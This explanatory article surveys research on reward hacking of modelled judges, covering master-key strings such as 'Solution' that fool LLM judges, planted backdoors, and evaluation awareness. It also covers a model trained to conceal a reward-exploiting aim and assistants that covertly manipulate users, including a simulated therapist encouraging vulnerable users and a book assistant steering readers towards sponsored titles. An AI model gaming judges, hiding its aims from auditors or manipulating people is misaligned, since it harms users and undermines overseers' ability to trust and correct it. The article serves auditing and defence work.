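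The detector also distinguished exploits from good answers that the reward model scored almost the same. In a test on 500 of each, all with high scores, the reward model averaged 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, and the detector averaged 0.89 and 0.21. An auditor with access to a model's internal numbers can therefore find exploits that don't show up in its scores, but no auditor can examine Ruth this way.

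The detector generalised to only some kinds of exploit. One trained on sycophancy recognised padding fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer between code gaming and either of the other two was only slightly better than guessing. Beigi and colleagues also warn that their method may miss failures that come from the human preferences. If raters liked tidy letters that recommend the expensive plan, the detector would learn that such letters are good.

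### Does the auditor have an advantage over the agent?

The auditor can query the frozen model without limit, but so can the assistant's training process. Training is also a search for high-scoring letters, and it may run much longer than the auditor's search.

Suppose an exploit appears in one letter in a million. The probability that it appears at least once in *N* letters is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

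If an exploit appears in about one in a million letters, an auditor who samples 100,000 letters has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. A training run with ten million letters is almost certain to produce it. Training also changes what the assistant writes, so an exploit that was rare when the auditor took the sample may be common a week later. And the auditor has to find every serious exploit, because the assistant can use any that the audit missed.

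Li and colleagues show that the two searches can have very different results. They trained a small language model to solve maths problems, with Qwen3-30B as its judge, and gave it no control tokens. In five of ten runs, the model found an exploit and got at least 200 wrong answers approved. Most of the wrongly approved answers, in these runs and in similar ones on easier problems, were blank. Patching the judge with the strings from the researchers' search prevented such exploitation in all ten runs, even though the model had found the blank-answer exploit by itself.

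Another judge, general-verifier, had looked much safer because the strings fooled it on less than 4 percent of wrong answers in every set of problems. Yet when the researchers used it for training, the model exploited it in all five runs. If a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge made one up and approved it. Omni-Judge was very vulnerable to the strings, but the model trained on it never found that weakness. These are only a few runs with a small model, but they suggest that an auditor who tries out a list of strings can miss exploits that a model will find in training and flag others that it won't.

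The auditor can respond by running the training first, as a rehearsal. The company trains a disposable assistant on the frozen model, reads the letters that score best, fixes what it finds and starts again. One rehearsal isn't enough, because chance affects which exploits each run finds. If a run has a 50 percent chance of finding an exploit, as with Qwen3-30B, three independent rehearsals will all miss it one time in eight. Rehearsals take computing time, but they let the auditor run the same search as the agent and stop it to look at the results.

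Recognising an exploit is often harder than generating it. A blank answer to a maths problem is obviously wrong, but if the disposable assistant produces a thousand tidy letters, each rated five stars, the auditor may conclude that training went well.

### Judges who vary, learn and warn one another

Nobody can search a person in this way, because Ruth would stop reading long before the thousandth letter, and her judgment would change as she read. This limits the agent as well as the auditor. Ruth may find the words "as you rightly asked" charming once and irritating by the fourth time, whereas they raise a frozen model's score by the same amount every time. She can also warn her sister, as the moderators of r/changemyview warned their members.

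People also differ from one another. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares human and simulated users of the same kind of agent. The human users asked questions in 9.8 percent of their messages, but the Nigerian participants did so in only 4.3 percent. An approach that exploits how one group talks to an assistant may fail with another. But an assistant with a million customers can find out what works on each group, and it can also rely on weaknesses that nearly everybody shares, such as underestimating a 1.5 percent charge.

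A company can imitate this variety by averaging the scores of several reward models, so that an answer has to fool most of them to score well. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, this method reduced sycophancy from 67.6 to 49.8 percent and code gaming from 56.9 to 40.6 percent, much less than the detector did. Models that learn from the same ratings tend to make the same mistakes, so an answer that fools one will often fool the others.

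### Flaws that somebody planted

Some flaws cannot be found by any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a firm to train a program for deciding on loans. The program is accurate on every test the bank runs, but the firm has hidden a *backdoor* in it that lets the firm get any application approved by slightly changing the amount requested.

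The first method uses digital signatures, which a secret key creates and a public key checks. The firm adds a signature checker to the program. If one part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the checker takes over and gives whatever decision the firm wants. Otherwise, the program works normally. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, nobody without the secret key can find, in any realistic amount of time, even one application on which the altered program and the original differ. The method works for any such program, though an auditor who reads the code may notice the checker.

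The second method hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The firm follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof depends on the presumed difficulty of certain other mathematical problems and covers only two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that networks usually undergo.

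A judge that approves or rejects letters makes the same kind of decision as the loan program. If the savings company bought its frozen customer from a dishonest supplier, a few odd characters in the text could get any letter approved, and the auditor could test the customer for years without discovering this.

The exploits that an assistant finds in training are accidental flaws, which anyone can stumble on. A planted flaw can be exploited only with the key, but it needs a much smaller change to the input, and somebody can plant it in a model that would otherwise have no such weakness. Neither the assistant nor the auditor has the key, so neither can discover the first kind of backdoor by trial and error. The theorem should worry a company that doesn't trust its supplier, but it gives little reason to think that an assistant's training will find flaws that a comparable search by the auditor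 could not.

How the flaw got in also matters. An attacker who bribed some of the raters could influence the frozen model only through their ratings. For flaws planted this way, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an auditor with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule that triggers the flaw, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If that many examples were enough to teach the model the rule, they are also enough to teach it to the auditor's copy. But the auditor first needs examples of the flaw in action, and the proof doesn't cover how to get them.

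The company may also be able to disable a backdoor that it can't find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible when the correct answers have certain mathematical properties. People's opinions of letters probably don't have those properties.

### Can the assistant tell that the customer is simulated?

Red-teaming the frozen model tests the judge. To find out how the assistant treats people, the company can let it talk to simulated customers, but the results may mislead if the assistant can tell them from real ones. An assistant with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, might treat simulated customers fairly and pressure real ones. Training on simulated users could produce this split even if the assistant didn't plan it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) warns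 that a chat model that can tell synthetic users from real ones may improve only for the synthetic users.

People can often tell that a simulated customer isn't real. *TRACER* (2026) reports that people who spotted simulated users built on ordinary chat models usually cited the lack of typos and other human imperfections, and the users' habit of giving too much information at once. Better simulators can be harder to spot. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared real and simulated users of a coding assistant and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. But an AI model may detect clues that people miss.

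Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Models vary widely in how often they mention their suspicions. The same paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced them more often as training progressed, with the rate rising from 20 to 80 percent. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 percent of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. An auditor therefore can't rely on the assistant to say when it has recognised a test.

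There is less evidence that models act on what they recognise. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, one model behaved unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. Two other models showed a gap in the same direction. But the episodes in which models suspected a test may have differed in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic influence of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the hazardous instruction.

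Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made tests more realistic and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. An AI judge compared their simulated coding sessions with real ones, and at first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 4.6 percent of the time. Building the sessions from real instructions, tools and code raised that rate to 32.8 percent (at 50 percent, the judge would be guessing). The model under test cheated about as often as before. However, the judge could still usually recognise the improved sessions, so a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it could still have passed. A scenario that threatened the model with shutdown remained easy to recognise whatever materials they used. Tests of serious manipulation may have the same problem, because the situation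 itself is suspicious.

A company with existing customers can avoid much of the simulation by using their real messages. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. The model showed about as much awareness of being tested as it did in real use. The researchers could also forecast how often it would misbehave after release, usually to within a factor of about five. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the replays did not reproduce the tools and other conditions of real use closely enough. Because the method tests only one reply at a time, the savings company could use it to see how a new assistant would answer Ruth's latest message, but not how several weeks of its answers would affect her.

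## How have exploits of modelled judges been caught, and which were missed?

Researchers discovered several of the best-documented exploits of modelled judges while training an agent or testing the finished one, rather than by red-teaming beforehand. Some exploits were obvious because they ruined the training run. Others left the scores looking good, and researchers found them only by using a second judge or because they had created the conditions for the exploit themselves.

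### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe an exploit that was easy to notice. They were training a language model to answer reasoning questions, with another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no, and the model received a reward for every yes. In one run, the answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, too short for much reasoning.

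At the same time, the *KL divergence* from the starting model surged. This number measures how far training has changed what a model writes. For each answer the model writes now, it compares the answer's current probability with its probability before training, and averages the logarithms of the ratios:

KL = average of ln(probability now / probability at the start)

If the model still writes much as it did before, the result is close to 0. An answer that is now 900 times as likely contributes ln 900, or about 6.8. Developers commonly track this number because a sudden jump can mean that the model's answers have become much narrower than usual.

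When the researchers read the answers, they found that the judge had been approving ones that contained only an opening, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step."

They then tried ten such strings, which they call "master keys", on a range of judges. The keys included a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in three other languages. They submitted each key as a complete answer to questions from five datasets, so every approval was a mistake. The table shows how often some of the judges approved the keys.

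| Judge | Average error rate | Worst rate for one key on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (judge in the collapsed run) | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All of these judges are more than a year old, but a larger model is not necessarily a safer judge. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged well and had fairly low error rates, but the rates rose again in the two largest models.

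Testing a judge with a single phrase can also miss exploits that use other phrases. General-Verifier accepted "Solution" as an answer less than 1 percent of the time on every dataset, but it accepted "Thought process:" for 87 percent of the questions from a school mathematics competition. An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning too, because the judge from the collapsed run agreed with human graders on 500 normal answers almost as well as the best judges did.

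To fix the weakness, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing training set for judges, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step answers, and kept only the first sentence of each. Most of these sentences described an approach without solving any of the problem. The researchers labelled them as wrong and added them to the 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge rejected nearly all of the ten master keys, even though none of the new examples matched them, and it was still about as accurate on normal answers. Li and colleagues later showed that some other strings could still fool it.

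This exploit was easy to notice because the simplest way to fool the judge was to write almost nothing. If a savings assistant instead learned to put "as you rightly asked" into letters of normal length, the length would not change and the KL divergence would probably rise only a little.

### Rising reward, falling competence

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, trained customer-service agents for jobs such as booking business travel. A user simulator plays the customer, while the agent replies and changes records in a database. A program, not the simulator, calculates the reward from how close the database comes to the correct final state. The agent still depends on the simulated customer for information, so it can raise its reward by getting the simulator to reveal more than a customer normally would.

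To study this risk, the researchers trained agents with the same simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2, at two temperatures. At 0.1 the simulated customer's messages were predictable, and at 1.0 they varied more. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner.

The researchers then tested the agents on a separate set of customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On the retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with the predictable customer peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The score of the agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually became the higher of the two. The sharp fall did not appear when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the tests.

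The reward curve looked like success because it tracked only the total success rate. Suppose an agent completes 60 percent of its tasks through its own competence and another 20 percent because a certain phrase makes the simulated customer give it a hint. Later in training, those shares are 50 and 40 percent. The curve has risen from 80 to 90 percent, even though the agent now completes fewer tasks through its own competence.

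Almost everything else can look normal in such a case. The conversations can be of normal length, and the database does end up in the right state. New tasks don't reveal the problem if the same simulator plays the customer, because the phrase still prompts it to give hints. Replaying the old conversations only reproduces the old successes.

Changing the simulator exposed the problem with little effort and put no real customers at risk. But Zeng and colleagues inferred the exploit from the gap between the two sets of scores. They suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw out hints or favourable replies, though an agent that had only got used to one simulated customer's way of talking would also do worse with another. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so this test could not reveal weaknesses that both simulators share.

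### Planting a bias in the judge

A second judge is most useful if researchers know that it lacks the first one's bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ensured this by adding the bias themselves. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks that an LLM judge marks against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. One judge gave the ordinary score, and another checked for a particular feature that earned a bonus:

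training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had the feature and 0 otherwise. In different runs, the feature was certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular output format. The model learned from the total of the clean score and the bonus, and the researchers tracked the clean score separately. In ordinary training, a developer sees only the total.

They tested each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the clean score eventually levelled off or fell while the total kept rising. In the other two, the model never started using the feature, perhaps because it is rare in answers of that kind.

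The researchers dated the start of exploitation to when the gap between the total and clean scores had grown and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. That date depends on where they set the two thresholds, so they tried twelve combinations and used the most common date.

They then tested whether detectors could find this date using only the tasks, the rubrics, the model's answers and the total scores. The most accurate detector was an AI agent that compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is and counts how often it occurs. The table compares it with a simpler monitor that examined each training step separately.

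| Rewarded feature | Task | Exploitation began at step | Agent's estimate | Simpler monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Health | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Certain words | Health | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Output format | Instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |

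The simpler monitor missed all three of the health runs, and showing it the scores did not help. A kind wish at the end of a health answer is suspicious only when most answers end with one and few did a hundred steps earlier, and seeing that requires comparing answers over time. The agent's largest error was for the output format, but the dates there also varied with the thresholds, from 301 to 443 across the twelve combinations.

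Exploitation tended to begin earlier when the exploited feature already accompanied good answers at the start of training. Self-praise, which accompanied weaker answers, took the longest to become common. There were only six runs, but the pattern suggests that a model may start with the exploits that look most like signs of quality, which is a problem for auditors.

The finished model trained on instructions with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 without the bonus. A company that checked its assistant only with Arena-Hard would therefore have recorded an improvement. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewards some of the patterns that this training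 encouraged.

Exploitation occurred in all six runs compared, so the comparison doesn't show how often the detectors raise false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, but a real judge may have many.

### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

A harmful habit is harder to find if the agent shows it only to a few people. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a small group rewarded the therapist for encouraging them to give in.

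The model still learned to pick out this group when it made up only 2 percent of users. Their background notes implied they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model encouraged these users and behaved properly with the rest, which earned more approval than treating everyone alike. The effect did not depend on the notes describing anyone as gullible, because other differences between the groups were enough.

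A reviewer who reads a random sample of conversations can easily miss a harmful habit that appears in only a few of them. If 2 percent of the conversations are harmful, a sample of 30 will contain none of them about 55 percent of the time, and a sample of 100 about 13 percent of the time. The habit would also barely change an average score.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did even worse at catching the behaviour. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. A general benchmark doesn't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so running more of its questions won't help detect it.

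The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75 percent of the data, the therapist remained almost as harmful, but its benchmark scores improved. A developer relying on the benchmarks would have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

As another remedy, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the model learned from them. This often reduced the harm, but in a setting where the model helped people book trips and the booking tool failed, the model learned a different manipulation that the filter often missed. Instead of telling users that the booking had gone through, as it did without the filter, it learned to talk them out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

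In the therapy setting, the filter identified most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

Williams and colleagues also gave the model a private space to reason before replying. The model rarely wrote down a harmful motive there, so an auditor searching that reasoning for an open admission would have found very little. It almost always justified encouraging the user as good for the user's well-being.

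The researchers knew where the harm was because they had created the vulnerable users. They could give the same simulated person a gullible or an independent character and compare the model's replies. A developer can run this paired test on any simulator but must first guess which trait matters. It may be easier to read the training conversations that earned a thumbs-up, because these contain the cues. An LLM judge reading training conversations could tell harmful replies from harmless ones in the therapy and political settings, but it often failed where the manipulation was subtler, as in the booking setting.

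These experiments used small models. Williams and colleagues argue only that a minority of real users might react as the simulated users did, not that the simulated feedback represents users in general. Their results suggest that a small minority would be enough.

### A model trained to hide its exploits

Researchers can also measure how well people find exploits by planting some. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of people investigate the model's secret aim, an exercise it called an *auditing game*. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods from the game later informed audits of production models.

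AI agents have since attempted the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13 percent of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or include numbers with needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited many of these biases. It also learned to exploit biases left out of this second stage, so it had picked up a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

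Finally, they trained it to keep this aim secret. Another AI model questioned it over several turns, and the training favoured replies that did not reveal the aim. Before this stage, the questioner could get the model to say that its odd habits came from reward-model biases. Afterwards, it almost never did so, even when the questioner already knew the secret or could write the start of the model's reply. The model still exploited the biases as often as before.

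Two less direct methods also failed on the rebuilt model, revealing almost nothing about its biases. In one, the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and in the other, it completed a passage explaining why "the assistant" behaved strangely. On the original model, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of attempts, respectively.

Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and examined the 20 that were most active overall at a certain point in the model's conversations. One was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged someone to vote. It was also active when the model processed the training documents about the biases, which suggests that the model had linked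 these habits to a common cause.

However, the researchers already knew which habits to look for. The same feature had mainly responded to technical and scientific text in the original Llama model, so its meaning was not obvious. The researchers did not run a new auditing game and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team solve it.

All of the odd habits were visible. Anyone could see a needless film recommendation in an answer about photosynthesis, but it was hard to work out what connected it with the decimal places. An auditor who has the frozen judge doesn't need the agent to confess, because a paired test would show whether the judge rewards the film recommendation. Marks and colleagues deliberately made their model unusually secretive, so the low rates of confession may exaggerate how hard it is to get a confession from an agent that picked up an exploit by accident.

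### How accurate are automatic detectors?

Most developers can't read every conversation from a training run, so they use language models to look for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined examples from eleven public datasets to measure how well this works. It tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. Each detector estimated the probability that a transcript contained reward hacking.

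The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, achieved an *AUROC* of 0.962. Given one hacked and one clean transcript picked at random, it gives the hacked one a higher probability of being hacked about 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the alarm threshold set at a probability of 50 percent, it classified 93 percent of the transcripts correctly and raised a false alarm on 3.5 percent of the clean ones.

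Even this rate of false alarms is a problem when exploits are rare. Suppose the savings assistant writes 100,000 letters and 100 of them contain an exploit. A detector that caught all 100 but also flagged 3.5 percent of the others would flag about 3,600 letters, and only one in 36 of those would contain an exploit. Somebody at the company would have to check the flagged letters, though that could still be much less reading than checking all 100,000.

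The four strongest detectors with results for all six datasets were less accurate on the two that contain long transcripts of an agent using tools over many turns. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on these two than on the other four. Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, dropped from 96.1 to 80.2 percent. Missed exploits explain much of the drop, since the share of hacks that the four detectors caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. But the two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks and labels, so tool use may not be the cause. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector overall, was more accurate on these two datasets than on the others.

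The overall results probably overstate how well these detectors would find exploits of a modelled person. The transcripts included no examples of sycophancy, which appears in the benchmark only in multiple-choice form. Also, 41 percent of the transcripts came from a dataset whose tasks describe the flawed measure that the answer can exploit. In one example, the score for a recommendation letter depends partly on how many positive words it contains. A detector can use that description to look for the exploit, but the savings company has no such description of its frozen customer's quirks.

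When a detector is part of the training signal, training also rewards whatever the detector misses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked in training.

### The exploits that nobody has found

A benchmark for detectors can contain only exploits that somebody has found or built. This creates a selection problem, because the exploits people find are probably easier to detect than the ones they miss.

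Suppose a savings company's frozen model of a customer has 100 exploits, 60 crude and 40 subtle. Auditors find 50 of the crude ones and 2 of the subtle ones, and use these 52 as a benchmark. A detector that recognises every crude exploit and no subtle ones will catch 50 of the 52, or 96 percent. It would catch only 60 percent of all 100, but the auditors can't calculate this without knowing about the 48 they missed.

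The published cases have the same bias. Zhao and colleagues investigated because a training run collapsed. If their model had found an exploit that kept its answers long and plausible, they might have reported a successful run. These cases therefore show how researchers caught some exploits, but not what share of exploits they catch.

One partial remedy is to test a detector on a kind of exploit it has never seen. Quan and colleagues trained a small detector on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. The training improved detection on five of the six held-out datasets, but on the other it lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729. Training on familiar exploits can therefore make a detector worse at finding unfamiliar ones. However, even the held-out datasets contain only exploits that people already knew about.

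Researchers can count misses properly if they plant the flaws themselves, as in the auditing game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this on a larger scale, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as sycophantic deference. Audit success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. The detection rate for planted behaviours may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for exploits that arise by accident. It could be too high, because some planted flaws are cruder than natural ones, or too low, because others come with training in concealment that an accidental exploit would lack.

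A company could also estimate how many exploits it has missed by having two teams audit the same frozen model independently and comparing what they find. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. For example, if the first team finds 20 exploits and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found, the second team has found half of the first team's exploits. Its 15 may therefore be about half of the total, which would mean about 30 exploits, of which the teams have found 25 and missed about 5.

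The calculation assumes that all exploits are equally easy to find. If some are crude and others subtle, both teams will tend to find the same crude ones, and the estimate will be too low.

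## Do people notice when an AI is manipulating them?

Auditors get no complaints from a frozen model, so they have to find its exploits themselves. A company that relies on live customers can also learn of manipulation from any customer who notices and reports it. But in most of the experiments that have tested whether people notice, only a minority did, and those who did often followed the AI's advice anyway.

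### Steering readers towards a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with an assistant built on one of five leading language models. The researchers marked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better than the rest, and people choosing freely would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

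People using the search page, which put sponsored books near the top, picked a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time. When the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61.2 percent did. Afterwards, only 22.3 percent of that group said they had perceived any bias. In another group, the researchers also told the assistant to hide its aim. It persuaded fewer people, 40.7 percent, but only 14.6 percent noticed any bias.

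The 14.6 percent figure may overstate how many readers noticed the persuasion, because some people suspect bias whatever an assistant does. Judging from the study's figures, about 10 percent reported bias even when the assistant described every book neutrally and only listed the sponsored ones first. Most of the books they named as promoted were not sponsored. Hidden persuasion therefore seems to have raised the share of suspicious readers by only about five percentage points.

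In a similar experiment, people noticed the manipulation far more often. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, gave people ten minutes to chat with an assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels before choosing one. The assistant secretly favoured one of them. About 61 percent of the 528 people in the analysis said it had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these knew which book it favoured.

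But the researchers had told everyone beforehand that the assistant served a seller who wanted to sell some books more than others. They then asked directly about steering and paid a bonus for correct answers. Ruth gets no such hints about the savings company's assistant. The book assistant also steered every participant, so the experiment can't show how many people would have suspected an honest assistant.

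### Ten manipulative replies in twenty-eight

People who fail to report manipulation afterwards might still have noticed it at the time. To test this, Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave 150 volunteers a button to flag any suspicious reply while they talked to a chatbot. The volunteers used the chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation, and it had instructions to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies. For example, it flattered them, claimed to have human memories, or praised one hotel warmly and described another in one flat sentence.

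Across all five groups, including those that received warnings, 80 percent of the volunteers flagged none of the ten manipulative replies. Those who had read definitions of the tactics beforehand flagged about 10 percent of the replies, compared with 3.7 percent in the group that had no help, but the difference could be due to chance. Some volunteers may have noticed manipulation and not bothered to flag it, so the rate of noticing could be higher than these figures.

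Volunteers flagged only 4 percent of the flattering replies, and they accepted the suggestion that came with the flattery 77 percent of the time. It is unclear how much the flattery influenced them, because the suggestion may have been good and no group received it without the compliment. The hotel choices are better evidence of harm, because half of the volunteers without help chose the favoured hotel, which cost more and had worse reviews.

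### Manipulative assistants that seemed helpful

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues compared two manipulative assistants with a neutral one. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money, such as which product to buy, or emotions, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One manipulative assistant had only a hidden aim, and the other also had a list of established psychological tactics.

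| | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found it helpful, financial tasks | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found it helpful, emotional tasks | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned ulterior motives, financial tasks | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned ulterior motives, emotional tasks | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

In the emotional tasks, people found the assistant with only a hidden aim about as helpful as the neutral one. Yet they switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with that assistant, compared with 12.8 percent with the neutral one. In the financial tasks, people switched to a harmful option about 60 percent of the time with either manipulative assistant. The rate with the neutral assistant was 28.3 percent in the paper's results section but 35.8 percent in its abstract.

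Nobody asked the participants about ulterior motives, so more of them may have suspected one than mentioned it. In the emotional tasks, the differences in how many mentioned one could be due to chance. In the financial tasks, adding the tactics roughly doubled the share who mentioned one but did not increase harmful switches, so an assistant's manipulation can become easier to notice without becoming more effective.

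A company doesn't need every customer to notice. If 13.2 percent of manipulated customers mention a hidden motive, the probability that at least one of 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.132)^20 ≈ 94 percent

This works well if the assistant manipulates everyone and honest assistants rarely attract such remarks. But if it manipulated only 2 percent of customers, the share of vulnerable users in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, fewer than three out of 1,000 customers would make a justified remark. The company would also receive about 25 mistaken remarks if honest conversations attracted them as often as the neutral assistant did in the emotional tasks.

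### What can an outside monitor see?

Some researchers have tried giving people a monitor that watches their conversations with an AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked an AI agent for advice on subjects such as managing their money. The agent had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards high-risk decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a related statement was.

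People who had no help moved 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting. From the third reply onwards, others saw labels that named the agent's tactic, highlighted the words it used and explained its hidden motive. These people moved only 3.3 points.

This monitor had unusual access, so its results may not show that outside monitors can generally see what the target misses. The agent had to choose a tactic and a motive before writing each reply, and the labels came from that plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was only moderate, with a *kappa* between 0.35 and 0.49 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). A language model given the same task reached a kappa of at most 0.11 with the researchers' labels.

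The experiment therefore shows that people resist better when somebody tells them what the agent is doing, but not that a monitor could work this out by reading the conversation. A company whose assistant learned during training to manipulate people would have no such plan to read. It could search the assistant's private reasoning, but harmful motives rarely appeared explicitly in the private reasoning of the simulated therapist that Williams and colleagues trained.

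In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, an automatic monitor that read the text recognised about 87 percent of the planned manipulative replies, while the volunteers flagged hardly any. The monitor also raised a false alarm on about a quarter of the other replies. The monitor's task was fairly easy, because its instructions defined the same five tactics the chatbot was told to use, and some of the tricks were crude.

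A monitor's best advantage may be that it can compare conversations. Ruth sees only the recommendation the assistant wrote for her, so she can't tell whether it would have praised another book just as warmly. Salvi and colleagues knew which books were sponsored and could compare how the assistant described those with how it described the rest. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book, and it attached caveats to the others much more often. When it was instructed to hide its aim, the difference shrank to 29 words, which was still easy to measure across hundreds of conversations.

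Some manipulation is visible only by comparing a model's answers to users with different preferences. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) studies advice in which a model abandons a stance it otherwise holds consistently because the user prefers a different one. The rate ranged from 5 to 56 percent across models. The user sees the agreeable answer but not the one the model would have given to somebody without that preference. Classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect this behaviour from a single response did better than language models without that training.

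The savings company can make this comparison too, by running a paired test on the assistant instead of the judge. If the assistant recommends the expensive plan to an anxious Ruth and the cheap plan to a calm one, the company has good evidence that it is exploiting her anxiety. The test works even if Ruth notices nothing, but it doesn't show how much the advice swayed her.

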